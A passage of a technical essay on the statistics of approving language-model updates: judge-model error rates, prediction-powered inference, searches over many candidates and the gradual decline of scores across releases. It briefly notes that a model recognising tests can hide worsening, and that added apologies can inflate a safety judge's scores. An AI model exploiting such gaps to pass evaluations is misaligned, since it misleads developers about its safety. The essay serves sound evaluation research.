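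Comparing tests with real use is a more direct check, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track this gap. But a candidate has no record of real use before its release, so the developer has to rely on a limited trial or on the gaps it measured for earlier versions. If it decides that a change in test recognition could hide up to 2 points of worsening, it can set aside 2 points of the 3-point margin and require the upper bound to be at or below 1 point. The evaluation would then need almost 20,000 items per benchmark, as in the earlier example of a 1-point margin.

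## What changes when one evaluator scores every benchmark?

An answer key can't determine whether a response gives usable help with fraud, so developers often use a judge model to score responses. If one judge scores all 40 benchmarks, a single flaw in it can distort all 40 estimated changes. The bounds described so far don't account for this because they reflect only how much the scores vary from item to item.

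A judge, like a medical test, has a sensitivity and a specificity. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. A response counts as harmful here if careful human labellers would call it harmful.

### How the judge's errors change the measured difference

If h is the true harm rate, the judge correctly flags a share h × sensitivity of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − h) × (1 − specificity). The measured harm rate is the sum of the two, which rearranges to

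measured rate = (1 − specificity) + h × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judges. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both versions of the model. When the developer subtracts one rate from the other, the first term cancels, and the measured change is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 times the true change. A true 3-point rise appears as 2.1 points, however many items the developer uses. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin would therefore allow a true worsening of about 4.3 points, because 3 / 0.7 ≈ 4.3.

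Error rates that differ between the versions are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful under both versions and the evaluator's specificity is 0.9 for both, but its sensitivity falls from 0.9 on the incumbent to 0.7 on the candidate because the candidate writes differently. The measured rate is 9% + 9% = 18% for the incumbent and 7% + 9% = 16% for the candidate, so the harm rate appears to improve by 2 points when it hasn't changed.

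When harm is rare, a change in the evaluator's specificity affects the measured harm rate more than an equal change in sensitivity, because most responses are harmless. At a harm rate of 10%, a 1-point fall in specificity raises the measured rate by 0.9 points, while a 1-point fall in sensitivity lowers it by 0.1 points.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared compressed language models with the originals and found an apparent change that came from the judge. One test asked each model to continue an article that opened with a stereotype, and two heavily compressed builds of Qwen3.6-27B often just repeated the opening. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled 55 of these repetitions as endorsing the stereotype for one build and 68 for the other, out of 800 answers each. A second judge, Google's Gemini, labelled none of them that way. After Ferrara added a rule for repeated openings, the measured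 change in endorsement was within 0.3 points of zero for both builds. Without the rule, endorsement would have appeared to rise by roughly 7 points for one build and 9 for the other.

Judge errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind under one judge and 11.5 under the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were worse at telling correct from incorrect answers when grading Gemma. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Two versions of one model would usually write more alike than these two models do, so the distortion from an update should usually be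 smaller.

Safety tests may be especially prone to such errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks, and found that on average the judges did slightly better than chance. The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. The four judges would probably do better on a full set of test responses. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. An update that makes a model apologise more could therefore improve its safety scores even if its responses are no safer.

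### Why the bounds fail together

A change in the tone or length of the candidate's responses can affect every benchmark that the judge scores. Suppose the new style leads the judge to understate the worsening by 2 points on all 40 benchmarks, while the other numbers stay as in the running example. The third column of the table shows how often all 40 upper bounds hold with Šidák's critical value. The last column shows how often a candidate exactly at the 3-point margin on one benchmark would pass that benchmark's non-inferiority test.

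| Items per benchmark | Standard error | All 40 bounds hold (target 95%) | Candidate at the margin passes (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.41 points | 11% | 41% |
| 2,190 | 0.68 points | under 0.1% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Adding items only tightens the bounds around the wrong value. Coverage never fell below 50% with the common run-level shift described earlier, but it can with a fixed bias in one direction. The bootstrap can't detect either the shift or the bias.

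In practice the bias would vary between benchmarks. The fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the measured harm rate by 2 percentage points on a benchmark with a true harm rate of 10%, but by only 0.2 points on one with a true rate of 1%. Those 0.2 points are still a fifth of the harm on the second benchmark.

Random judge noise is much less of a problem because it appears in the data as flipped scores, which the ordinary standard error and the bootstrap both take into account. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 makes its errors independently on each response, and the update doesn't change whether the response to any item is harmful. An item's scores before and after the update then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if the responses are harmful and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if they are harmless. At a 10% harm rate, 19% of scores flip, and the standard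 error with 500 items is 2.0 points. Averaging several scores for each response reduces the noise.

Scoring the same responses twice measures the judge's noise but not its bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time would look perfectly reliable.

### When two judges score the same responses

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, studied how models respond to harmful requests written partly in Chinese or Spanish and partly in English. Two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, scored every response. In a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching from the Haiku judge to the Qwen judge raised the share of responses judged unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. But the estimated effect of translating the harmful part fell only from 11.5 points to 9.9.

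In the main study, the researchers compared translating the instruction, such as "write a script", with translating the harmful content. For the two main models, the choice of judge changed the estimated differences by at most 1.1 points, but it changed whether some of them were statistically significant. Both models refused about 5 points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful content was. After correction for six tests, neither difference was significant under the first judge (both p-values 6.5%), but both were under the second (p-values 1.7% and 2.5%). The outcome of a release rule with a sharp threshold could also depend on the judge, even if the estimates barely change.

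These comparisons were fairly stable, probably because each one compared the same model's responses to nearly the same request. The judge's errors would be similar on both sides and largely cancel. The researchers had people label 185 of the responses, but only five or six for each combination of model and languages, which was too few to check whether the error rates were equal.

The errors cancelled much less in one of Ferrara's comparisons. When the model Gemma-4-31B was compressed to 2.2 bits per weight, its rate of endorsing stereotypes rose by 16.9 points when Claude scored the answers and by 5.0 points when Gemini scored the same answers. Ferrara checked both judges against a human annotator on 80 answers, but none came from Gemma-4-31B, so the check can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

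### High agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with people on a small sample, and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo tested this practice in simulations where the compared conditions were equal but the judge had a systematic bias. For many measures of agreement on numeric ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

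A likely explanation is that a noisy judge produces wide error bars, which hide a small systematic error. A judge that follows human ratings closely adds little noise, so the same error looks statistically significant.

On pass/fail scores, agreement was a better guide to the false positive rate, but still not a sufficient one. It is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Higher kappas came with fewer false positives, but in one setting the false positive rate was about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81. A developer that checks 40 benchmarks with such a judge could easily report several regressions that don't exist, even after a Bonferroni correction.

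### Correcting the scores with human labels

One correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the earlier equation for the true harm rate:

h = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the judge's scores, using sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled responses. Reusing the same estimates for every later model makes the bias worse if the error rates have changed. In the example where sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.7, correcting with the incumbent's error rates would increase the false improvement from 2 points to 2.5. Fiedler found the same problem in mathematics, where Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were almost equally accurate. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 points, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 8.9 points.

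Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this by estimating the judge's error in the comparison itself. The developer draws a random sample of items and has people label both versions' responses to each one, ideally without knowing which version wrote which. The corrected estimate is

average judged change on all items + average of (human change − judged change) on the labelled items.

If the judge's scores improve by 2 points, but on the labelled items the change in human scores is 3 points worse than the change in the judge's, the corrected estimate is a 1-point decline. This correction allows the judge's error rates to differ between the versions, and the developer doesn't need to know why they differ.

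Arawjo gives a simulated example that resembles a small update. New style rules shorten an assistant's written feedback and improve it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scores longer feedback higher, so its scores on 60 items show essentially no difference. Correcting the estimate with human labels on 15 items gives an improvement of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which would have reassured most developers.

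Arawjo applied this correction to nine common statistical tests and simulated more than 2,000 settings with no true difference for each test. The corrected tests kept their false positive rates close to 5% when the labelled items were a random sample, but did less well otherwise. For example, a developer that labels only the responses the judge flagged would never find the harmful ones the judge passed. The developer can still oversample flagged responses if it draws at random within each group and reweights the results, as Ferrara did for the 80 answers.

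PPI's intervals can miss the true difference. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI got the direction right, but three of its four intervals lay entirely above Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points. In theory, the correction is valid with any judge when the labelled sample is large and random, so the labelled questions may have been unrepresentative.

### The labels set the width

Call the human change minus the judged change on an item the gap. With N items in total, of which a random n have human labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is

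variance of human change / N + variance of gap × (1/n − 1/N).

In the running example, N is 500 and the variance of the human change is 0.1. Suppose the gap also has a variance of 0.1, and people label 100 items per benchmark. The total variance is 0.0002 + 0.1 × (0.010 − 0.002) = 0.0010, so the standard error is 3.16 points. Multiplying by 3.016 gives a simultaneous margin of error of about 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 when the developer relied on the judge's scores alone.

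A gap variance of this size is realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the main judge disagreed with the human labels on whether a response was unsafe for 7 of 185 responses. If its errors on an item's two responses were independent, the gap variance would be about 0.07. For refusals, which are easier to recognise, the gap variance would be about 0.03.

| Judged items per benchmark | Labelled items per benchmark | Margin of error, gap variance 0.10 | Margin of error, gap variance 0.02 |
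|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 9.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |

With a gap variance of 0.10, the judge's scores add no precision, since 100 human labels alone would give the same 9.5-point margin of error. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. In large samples, this makes the result at least as precise as using the labels alone. If the judged change also has a variance of 0.10, the best weight is one half, and the margin of error falls to 8.5 points.

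Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of labels,

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, here the paired differences. If ρ² is 0.4 and the judge scores 500 items, 100 labels are worth 147. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge at all below 0.2. The recommended minimum is 30 labelled items per condition, which is far too few for the bounds needed here. The developer should also tune the judge's prompt on separate data, because tuning it on the labelled items would make its errors look smaller than they are.

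The developer doesn't need simultaneous bounds for the release decision, but labels are still the main cost. With 10,000 judged items and a gap variance of 0.02, an unchanged candidate would need about 530 labelled items per benchmark to have a 90% chance of passing all 40 non-inferiority tests. Few developers would pay for the resulting total of about 42,000 labelled responses at every update, so it makes sense to concentrate the labels on the benchmarks that matter most.

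Pooling the labels across benchmarks would require fewer labels. With 100 labels on each of 40 benchmarks, the average gap over all 4,000 has a standard error of only 0.5 points. But applying that average to every benchmark is valid only if the judge's bias is the same on all of them, and the earlier calculation showed that the bias changes with the harm rate.

### Combining PPI with the max-statistic

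With PPI, the developer replaces each centred paired difference in the multiplier bootstrap with

(judged change − its mean) + (N/n) × (gap − its mean),

where the second part is zero for items without labels. The factor N/n is there because each labelled item stands for N/n items in the benchmark. The developer computes the standard error from these numbers and runs the bootstrap as before. Chernozhukov and colleagues allow for this kind of substitution, in which the bootstrap uses estimates of each item's contribution to the error.

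The critical value stays close to 3.016 when the benchmarks share a judge but have separate items and labels. The correction estimates the judge's bias separately on each benchmark, so the errors in those estimates are independent. If people label the same responses on several criteria, the errors become correlated, and the bootstrap captures that correlation.

For rare harms, the labelled sample has the same weakness as a small benchmark. If the human labels and the judge agree on all 100 items, the estimated gap variance is zero and the correction treats the judge as perfect. With 40 Bonferroni bounds, however, the exact upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 6.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each condition, one with a judge error in each direction. This keeps the estimated variance above zero but doesn't make the bound exact.

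### When the judge changes between runs

Developers also update the models used as judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of five judges that scored student essays. The severity of the scores shifted in all five comparisons, but not in a consistent direction. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell with Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of judges with frozen weights score research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a specific justification for each. If a judge like that scored a model before and after an update, nearly every paired difference would be zero, and the bounds would be very narrow and reassuring.

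Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on items of known quality, with about 200 calls, before relying on it. If the scores have only shifted, the developer can recalibrate them. If the judge now ranks items differently, the developer has to rescore the old material. If the judge no longer separates good items from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, and have since tried them on only two more pairs of judges.

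A judge's scores can also change when its model stays the same. When Ferrara rescored 150 answers a day later, 24 of Gemini's 75 endorsement verdicts were reversed and no new ones appeared. The cause was probably a software update that added about 520 tokens before the scoring prompt. In one comparison that spanned the update, Gemini's measured change in endorsement went from −0.4 to −7.0 points. Ferrara had also regenerated the answers, but Claude's result moved by less than a point.

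The remedy is to save the incumbent's responses and have the current judge score them again alongside the candidate's. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a price of $0.00156 per call. At that price, rescoring 20,000 short responses would cost about $31. Long agent transcripts would cost more.

Rescoring ensures that the same judge scores both versions, but the judge may be more accurate on one than the other. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on responses from stronger models were less accurate on responses from weaker ones. If the older version is the weaker model, its scores may contain more errors.

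Li detects changes in the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled responses that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the responses stay the same, only the judge can cause a shift in their scores. When a different Gemini model replaced the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 simulated streams. But an anchor set consists of old responses, so the developer also needs labels on the candidate's own responses to detect whether an unchanged judge mis-scores their new style.

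### What a panel of judges can fix

Using several judges reduces random noise and the influence of any one judge's quirks. It helps much less with mistakes that the judges share. If k equally good judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes it worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of similar judges could raise this only to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

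Treating each judge's vote as a separate observation makes the results look more certain than they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) took 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs of responses. Counting the votes separately put the result 2.03 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once put it at 1.52. A developer using a panel of judges should therefore average their scores for each response before computing the paired differences.

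Mixing judges from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they used the same prompt. Mixing does help against judges' preference for responses from their own family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found in all four families tested. Both versions in a model update come from the same family, so a constant preference would cancel out when their scores are compared. It might not cancel out if the developer trained the candidate on the judge's outputs or scores.

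Arawjo shows that even a careful panel of judges can mislead. Six judges from six providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed with trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66. The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated the essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. After a PPI correction with 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant. When the choice of essays to label was randomly repeated 300 times, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

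A panel can still reduce the number of human labels the developer needs for the same bound, because the gap variance is smaller if the panel's average score is closer to the human score than any single judge's. Disagreement within the panel is also useful. If two judges estimate very different changes on a benchmark from the same responses, at least one of them is wrong, so that benchmark should be among the first that people label.

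## What happens when updates are frequent and candidates are many?

The guarantees so far cover one candidate that the developer chose before looking at the test results. In practice, a training run produces many checkpoints, and the developer wants to release the best one. Simultaneous bounds for 40 benchmarks account for the 40 chances of error on one candidate, but each additional candidate adds 40 more.

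### Searching for a candidate that passes

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over as many as 100 candidates, using 2,048 observations for each. Every candidate was 2.05 points worse than the incumbent, just over the 2-point margin. Each had roughly a 4% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. When the developer could release any candidate that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials.

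Those candidates were only 0.05 points over the margin, so the 97.5% shows how quickly the chance of a wrong pass grows with the number of candidates, not how often a search does serious damage. Treating their errors as independent is also pessimistic for checkpoints from one training run. If 100 candidates were exactly at the margin and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, at least one would pass about 19% of the time, which is still almost four times the intended rate.

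One remedy is to divide the allowed 5% error rate among the candidates. With 100 candidates, the developer tests each at 5%/100 = 0.05%. The chance that any unacceptable candidate passes is then at most the sum of these shares, 5%, so the developer may release whichever passing candidate it likes. In the simulation, this lowered harmful releases to 3.0%. The developer need not also divide by the number of benchmarks, because each candidate must still pass all 40 tests. The stricter level raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.29. In the running example, a harmless candidate would need about 4,100 items per benchmark for a 90% chance of passing, up from 2,190.

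Testing in a fixed order avoids that cost:

1. Use separate development data to put the candidates in order.
2. Test the first candidate on all 40 benchmarks at the full 5% level.
3. If it passes, test the next one at 5%, and stop at the first failure.
4. Release any candidate that passed, or keep the incumbent if none did.

This works because the developer can't pass any unacceptable candidate without passing the first unacceptable one in the order, and the chance of passing that one is at most 5%, however long the list is. But a single failure ends the search, so a poor order can block good candidates. It makes sense to start with the most cautious update and work towards the most ambitious.

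The simplest approach is to choose one candidate on development data and test only that one on separate items. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a constructed update that improved seven slices by 14 points and worsened the eighth by 6. The test used a 1-point margin. The developer chose one of 441 blends of the old and new weights this way, and never released a harmful blend across nine settings with 4,000 trials each. With 2,048 examples per slice in each data set, the released models kept 42% of the update's average gain. The researchers built the example so that blending would help, so the 42% is weak evidence about real models.

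All of these procedures keep the incumbent when no candidate passes. The incumbent's paired difference from itself is zero on every item, so keeping it can't breach a margin and uses none of the error budget. The attempt then has to end, because repairing the candidate and testing it again on the same items would continue the search, and the 5% error limit would no longer hold.

In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, the search found accurate candidates, but the test had too few examples to approve any of them. Further training on only half the digits had lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. By searching 121 blends on development data, the researchers found candidates with about 94.9% accuracy. Further training on all ten digits raised accuracy to 95.9%, but the candidates found after that training also failed the test.

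### Why the best score is too high

Picking the best-scoring of many candidates also makes the scores a developer reports look too good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent on a 500-item benchmark, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best-scoring one will appear to be 1.9 points better than the incumbent.

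In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the winner's curse on public leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of tasks, rank the models again, and measure how much higher the winner scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. the estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 records set there in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent the winner's curse, because it comes from sampling noise.

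Developers do test many candidates before a release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, before it released Llama 4. Providers could choose which scores to disclose.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for reporting results after a search over prompts or programs. The search uses its own items and ends with a fixed shortlist. SIREN then splits a separate pool of items in half at random, ten times. In each split, it uses scores on one half to assign a weight to every shortlisted candidate, then takes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. The final estimate is the mean of the ten weighted averages.

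SIREN computes its error bars with a multiplier bootstrap that draws one random number per item. An item can affect the estimate directly, through the averaged scores, or indirectly, by changing the weights. SIREN adds both effects before multiplying by the random number. The largest absolute result across all systems and search budgets then gives simultaneous bounds. The method needs weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer in each split instead lowered the coverage of 95% intervals to 89.8% for nearly tied candidates.

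SIREN was tested on maths and law questions with 11 open models. The winner's score on the items used to select it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. The reference value is the expected score when the shortlisted candidates are weighted by SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal by default. A candidate that scores 10 points above another gets only 11% more weight. Much of the gap therefore exists because the winner really is better than the average shortlisted candidate. Picking the winner on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half lowered the reported score by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

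A developer releasing one particular candidate needs a bound for that candidate and can get one from a single test on fresh items. SIREN is better suited to claims about a tuning method, such as how much a larger search budget improves the result.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a set of plausible winners instead of a single one. It uses multiple comparisons with the best, a method that drops a model from the set only if the data show that another is better. The familywise error rate covers all the comparisons. In simulations based on a public leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time, and the 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

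If such a set contains a dozen candidates that could plausibly be the most helpful, the developer can choose the one with the best safety results on development data. But a candidate can remain in the set simply because the test was small, so the chosen candidate still has to pass a non-inferiority test.

### Twelve releases a year

Even a developer that tests only one candidate at a time accumulates errors. With one independent check a month, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. For alarms, this is the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of harmless updates. For non-inferiority tests, it is the worst-case chance of wrongly passing at least one candidate, which occurs when every candidate is exactly at the margin on one benchmark and far better than the margin on the rest.

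The developer can split one 5% error budget evenly across the year's twelve releases, which gives each release 0.42%. If it doesn't know how many releases there will be, it can give each one a smaller share than the last, with the shares shrinking fast enough that their total never exceeds 5%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) gives the k-th update a share proportional to 1/k² and tests each update on fresh data. The first update then gets 3.0%, the twelfth 0.02% and the hundredth 0.0003%.

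| Error budget | Critical value | Items per benchmark for a 90% chance of passing | Chance of passing with 2,190 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every release | 1.645 | 2,190 | 90% |
| 5% shared equally by 12 releases | 2.64 | 3,270 | 23% |
| 5% for all future releases, at the 12th | 3.53 | 4,430 | under 0.1% |
| 5% for all future releases, at the 100th | 4.52 | 5,940 | under 0.1% |

The last two columns are for a harmless candidate in the running example, with independent errors. A developer that never enlarges its benchmarks would soon be unable to release anything, but the number of items needed to avoid this grows slowly.

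The count has to include failed attempts. *SGM* (2025), which applies such a budget to systems that modify themselves, counts every confirmation attempt, whether or not the system adopts the change. If the developer counted only releases, it could retry each month until a candidate passed.

A developer could also control the false discovery rate over the whole sequence, which would allow a small share of releases to be bad. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), many methods for this assume independent tests, which is hard to ensure when each candidate builds on feedback from earlier ones. Methods based on e-values don't need this assumption.

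### How small losses add up

Spreading the error budget doesn't stop gradual decline. If each version is allowed to score up to 1 point lower than the last, twelve releases can lower a benchmark score by 12 points even if every decision is correct.

Random error makes the full 12-point loss very unlikely. Suppose each benchmark has 20,000 items, roughly what a 1-point margin requires, and every monthly candidate is 0.5 points worse than the incumbent on one benchmark and clearly better on the others. Each candidate would pass about 72% of the time, so the score on that benchmark would fall by an average of 4.3 points over the year. A larger or smaller monthly loss would not make the average decline noticeably faster.

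Drug researchers call it "bio-creep" when a series of approvals ends with a drug much worse than the original. This can happen because each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity and be at most 5 points worse on the other.

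In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the final approved version.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
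| Compare with the latest version, 5% per test | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version, 5% per test | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, shared error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing only with the original prevented it, but once the software had improved, the original was too low a standard, and the policy approved updates that lost much of the improvement. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems. By the intersection-union argument, the extra comparisons need no correction. Feng and colleagues run the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure.

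The policy allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. A test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window, so the policy never runs out of budget, but it gives no guarantee over the software's whole lifetime. It was slower to approve real improvements than testing only against the latest version. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, its average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the simpler test.

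For a language model, the developer has to keep old versions running and test them on every new set of items. Using a single fixed reference, replaced perhaps once a year, would reduce this work. More items are likely to flip between versions a year apart, and doubling the flip rate doubles the number of items needed. Comparing against an older version is still far more practical than dividing a yearly 1-point tolerance into twelve margins of 0.083 points, each requiring about 2.8 million items per benchmark.

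### Checking results as they arrive

A developer may also want to stop an evaluation as soon as the outcome looks clear. Ordinary bounds don't allow this, because each check adds another chance of error. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times during each evaluation. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method.

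Anytime-valid tests, such as the betting bounds described earlier, keep their error guarantee however often the developer checks the results for one candidate. Each new candidate requires a new test with its own share of the error budget.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas for programs that repeatedly edit themselves. In each round, a batch of candidates and the current program attempt the same tasks in one random order. The round ends when the method accepts a candidate, establishes that none is good enough, or runs out of budget, in which case the current program stays. The error rates of all the rounds add up to at most the chosen total. In six recorded runs, the method decided every round correctly using 19% of the possible scores on average.

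The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so accepting a candidate that is better on those tasks but worse on similar ones counts as correct. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues found that the accepted edits also raised accuracy on fresh tasks.

### When the developer has used the items before

All the bounds for a population of items assume that the candidate doesn't depend on which items the developer drew. Training on those items breaks this assumption. Suppose training on a benchmark's own 500 prompts corrects 20 responses without improving the model's behaviour on similar requests. The estimate shifts by 4 points in the candidate's favour, enough to hide a worsening larger than the 3-point margin. The bootstrap can't detect this because it treats the corrected items as ordinary improvements. The same happens if public benchmark items accidentally end up in the training data.

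Tuning on the results has a similar but weaker effect. If the developer keeps the changes that raise a benchmark score and drops the others, it selects partly for luck on the benchmark's items, and later candidates inherit those changes. Balachandran writes that fixed test suites are "exhausted by repeated use".

A developer can safely reuse a test set if the released results reveal very little about its items. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes revealing only whether each candidate passed, and dividing the error budget across every possible history of decisions. Suppose the team training the candidates learns one pass-or-fail result per month. Its choice of the next candidate can then depend on the test items only through those results, so a year of testing could involve at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹ = 4,095 different candidates. Dividing 5% by 4,095 gives a critical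 value of 4.22. In the running example, one set of about 5,500 items per benchmark would be enough for the whole year, compared with twelve fresh sets of 3,270 items each.

The saving disappears if the team also learns which of the 40 benchmarks failed, because the number of possible histories then grows so fast that the reused set would have to be larger than the twelve fresh ones combined. But the team has to see the failures to fix them. The developer therefore needs two sets of items, an open one for reading failures and improving the model, and a closed one for the release decision.

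Fresh items avoid the problem but cost more, especially if people have to label the responses. Balachandran reduces labelling by running both versions on live traffic and labelling only a sample of the inputs where their outputs differ. In tests on small models, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random. The method assumes that identical outputs get identical scores and explicitly excludes open-ended responses scored by a judge. It could work for a safety classifier that sorts requests into allowed and blocked, but not for most of the benchmarks discussed here.

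Fresh items can also come from a changing population, as users find new tasks and attackers find new jailbreaks. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over a sequence of updates require all the data to come from the same distribution. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the set of acceptable updates kept changing. Their error-controlled policy averaged 68.7% on both sensitivity and specificity, while a policy of never updating averaged 71.1%. They recommend checking that comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before using the error-controlled policy, and having experts do a full review every few years.
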